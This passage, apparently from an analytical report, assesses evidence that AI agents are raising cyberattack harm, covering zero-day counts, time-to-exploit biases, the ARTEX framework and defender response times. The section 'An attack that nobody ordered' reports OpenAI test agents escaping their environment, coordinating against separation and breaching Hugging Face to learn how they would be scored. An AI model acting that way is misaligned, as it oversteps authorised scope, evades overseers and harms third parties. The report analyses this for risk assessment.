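The last row is approximate because it is the difference between the other two, and the zero-day averages are rounded. Already disclosed flaws account for about four of the seven extra flaws a month. In *Google*, Greig (2026) quotes the team as attributing the rise to quick use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". One would expect this pattern if attackers used agents to turn patches into exploits, but Google says only that this is "possible".

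The increase in zero-days depends heavily on August, which had 22. Without August, the average for the eight months falls from 11 a month to about 9.4, not much above the 8 a month in 2025. Google warns that with so few exploited flaws, the monthly counts can move with software makers' disclosure schedules and bursts of activity by particular attackers.

These figures also count flaws rather than victims or money. A flaw that attackers used once counts as much as one they used against hundreds of organisations, so the table could miss a large increase in harm or exaggerate a small one.

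A survey that Reuters published on 30 November comes closer to measuring harm. Several of the 16 technology, security and insurance firms surveyed reported that intrusions rose by 30% to 100% in October compared with earlier periods, according to El Balad's *FBI يطلق برنامجاً لمواجهة الهجمات السيبرانية المدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The timing fits the spread of ARTEX. But several firms out of 16 are not a representative sample, the firms may have counted intrusions differently, and security firms benefit when customers are worried.

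### Fewer days between disclosure and attack

Attackers also seem to be exploiting flaws sooner. The security firm Cybermindr put the average time to exploit a vulnerability at five days in 2025, down from earlier years, according to a collection of industry claims on longform.social. Another firm, ReliaQuest, used a different method and also found a sharp fall, which it wrote "strongly indicates" a major technological advance, probably generative AI.

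That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The time would also shorten if more researchers published working exploits, if patches came with more detailed descriptions, or if criminal groups became better organised. ReliaQuest inferred the cause from the trend. To show that AI was responsible, it would need to know which attackers used AI and whether they were faster than the others.

Averages of this kind also tend to make attacks look faster in recent years than in older ones, unless the researcher allows for attacks that haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit half of the flaws they ever use 5 days after disclosure and the other half after 200 days. The true average is 102.5 days, but a researcher who looks only at flaws disclosed in the past month will see just the quick half and report an average of 5 days. A fair comparison would use the same observation period for each year's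 flaws, say 90 days.

Individual cases avoid this problem, but they don't establish a trend. The BeyondTrust and PaperCut attacks both came roughly four days after disclosure or after the first working exploits. Four days is short for an organisation that installs updates monthly, whether or not the attackers used an agent.

### An attack that nobody ordered

An agent can also attack a system that its operator never asked it to touch. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents left their test environment and got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had asked them to attack something, but not Hugging Face.

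METR investigated the incident independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. It found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test would score them. They were therefore pursuing the task OpenAI had set, but by means it had not authorised.

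The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An operator who doesn't know about an attack can't stop it or warn the victim, who may spend days looking for a criminal when there isn't one.

Conventional software can also do unintended harm. A scanner can crash a fragile server, and the NotPetya worm spread to companies worldwide. But a worm repeats fixed techniques, while OpenAI's agents selected a target outside their assignment and worked out how to reach it, which neither a fuzzer nor Metasploit can do.

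An incident like this raises the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm, though no attacker decided to make them. Identity checks and bans on criminal users don't prevent it. The most likely source is the developers who test the strongest models, since they run those models before release and sometimes without the usual safeguards. But these developers are few and easy to find, and they can switch their agents off, which nobody can do with a criminal's copy of ARTEX.

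One incident shows that such attacks can reach a real company, but it isn't enough to calculate a rate, because developers run an enormous number of tests and most presumably end without an intrusion. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it has strengthened its security.

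### Old weaknesses

Sceptics argue that attackers still break into systems the way they always have. In March 2026, Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division said that AI was speeding up attacks without changing how they unfold, according to CyberScoop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world, security basics still matter*. The cases since then largely support him. Google's team says that the mechanics of intrusions "remain the same" and gives stolen passwords and unpatched systems as examples. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no ability that ordinary attackers lacked.

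In the ARTEX cases, too, the ConnectWise intruders tried to enter customers' accounts with stolen application identities, and the South Korean institutions lacked a basic protection. Attackers get in through disclosed flaws much less often than headlines suggest, and they used only 0.23% of those flaws. Deception also remains useful to them. Amazon saw attackers use live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, and in 2025 North Korean operatives used Claude to invent profiles that got them jobs at large American companies. Both schemes used AI, but neither deception required an agent that could break into systems.

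This supports the sceptics' view that most organisations should start with ordinary precautions, but it doesn't show that agents add little to the harm. A break-in can involve both a stolen password and an agent, because an agent can find the password, try it on a thousand systems and act on whichever one accepts it. Schneier and his co-authors argued in 2025 that AI agents can be useful to attackers without being more sophisticated than people, as long as they are better in speed, scale or scope. ARTEX has mainly added speed and scale. In June, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that a suspected Chinese group was already using agents against Asian technology firms, with a memory system that let the agents map a target and switch between tools by themselves.

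Bilnoski's emphasis has changed. In September he said that AI was "taking actors to the next level", and CyberScoop reported that he expected AI-enabled attacks to keep getting worse. This is consistent with what he said in March, because a faster attack can do more damage even if it follows a familiar course.

How much speed matters depends on how quickly defenders react. If they expel an intruder after 24 hours on average, as assumed for the simulated networks, a three-hour intrusion succeeds about 88% of the time and one that takes three and a half days about 3% of the time. OKDIARIO reports that attackers who used a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America needed three to four days to take over a network. Schools and universities often have slower defences than assumed here, which may be why the attackers had days to work.

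Today's agents lose some of this advantage because they generate a lot of traffic and leave many traces. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity". If this helped defenders expel the three-hour intruder after six hours on average instead of 24, the intruder's chance of success would fall from 88% to 61%. Defenders benefit only if someone is watching and has the authority to cut off an account in the middle of the night. Google expects agents to become stealthier as frameworks and models improve.
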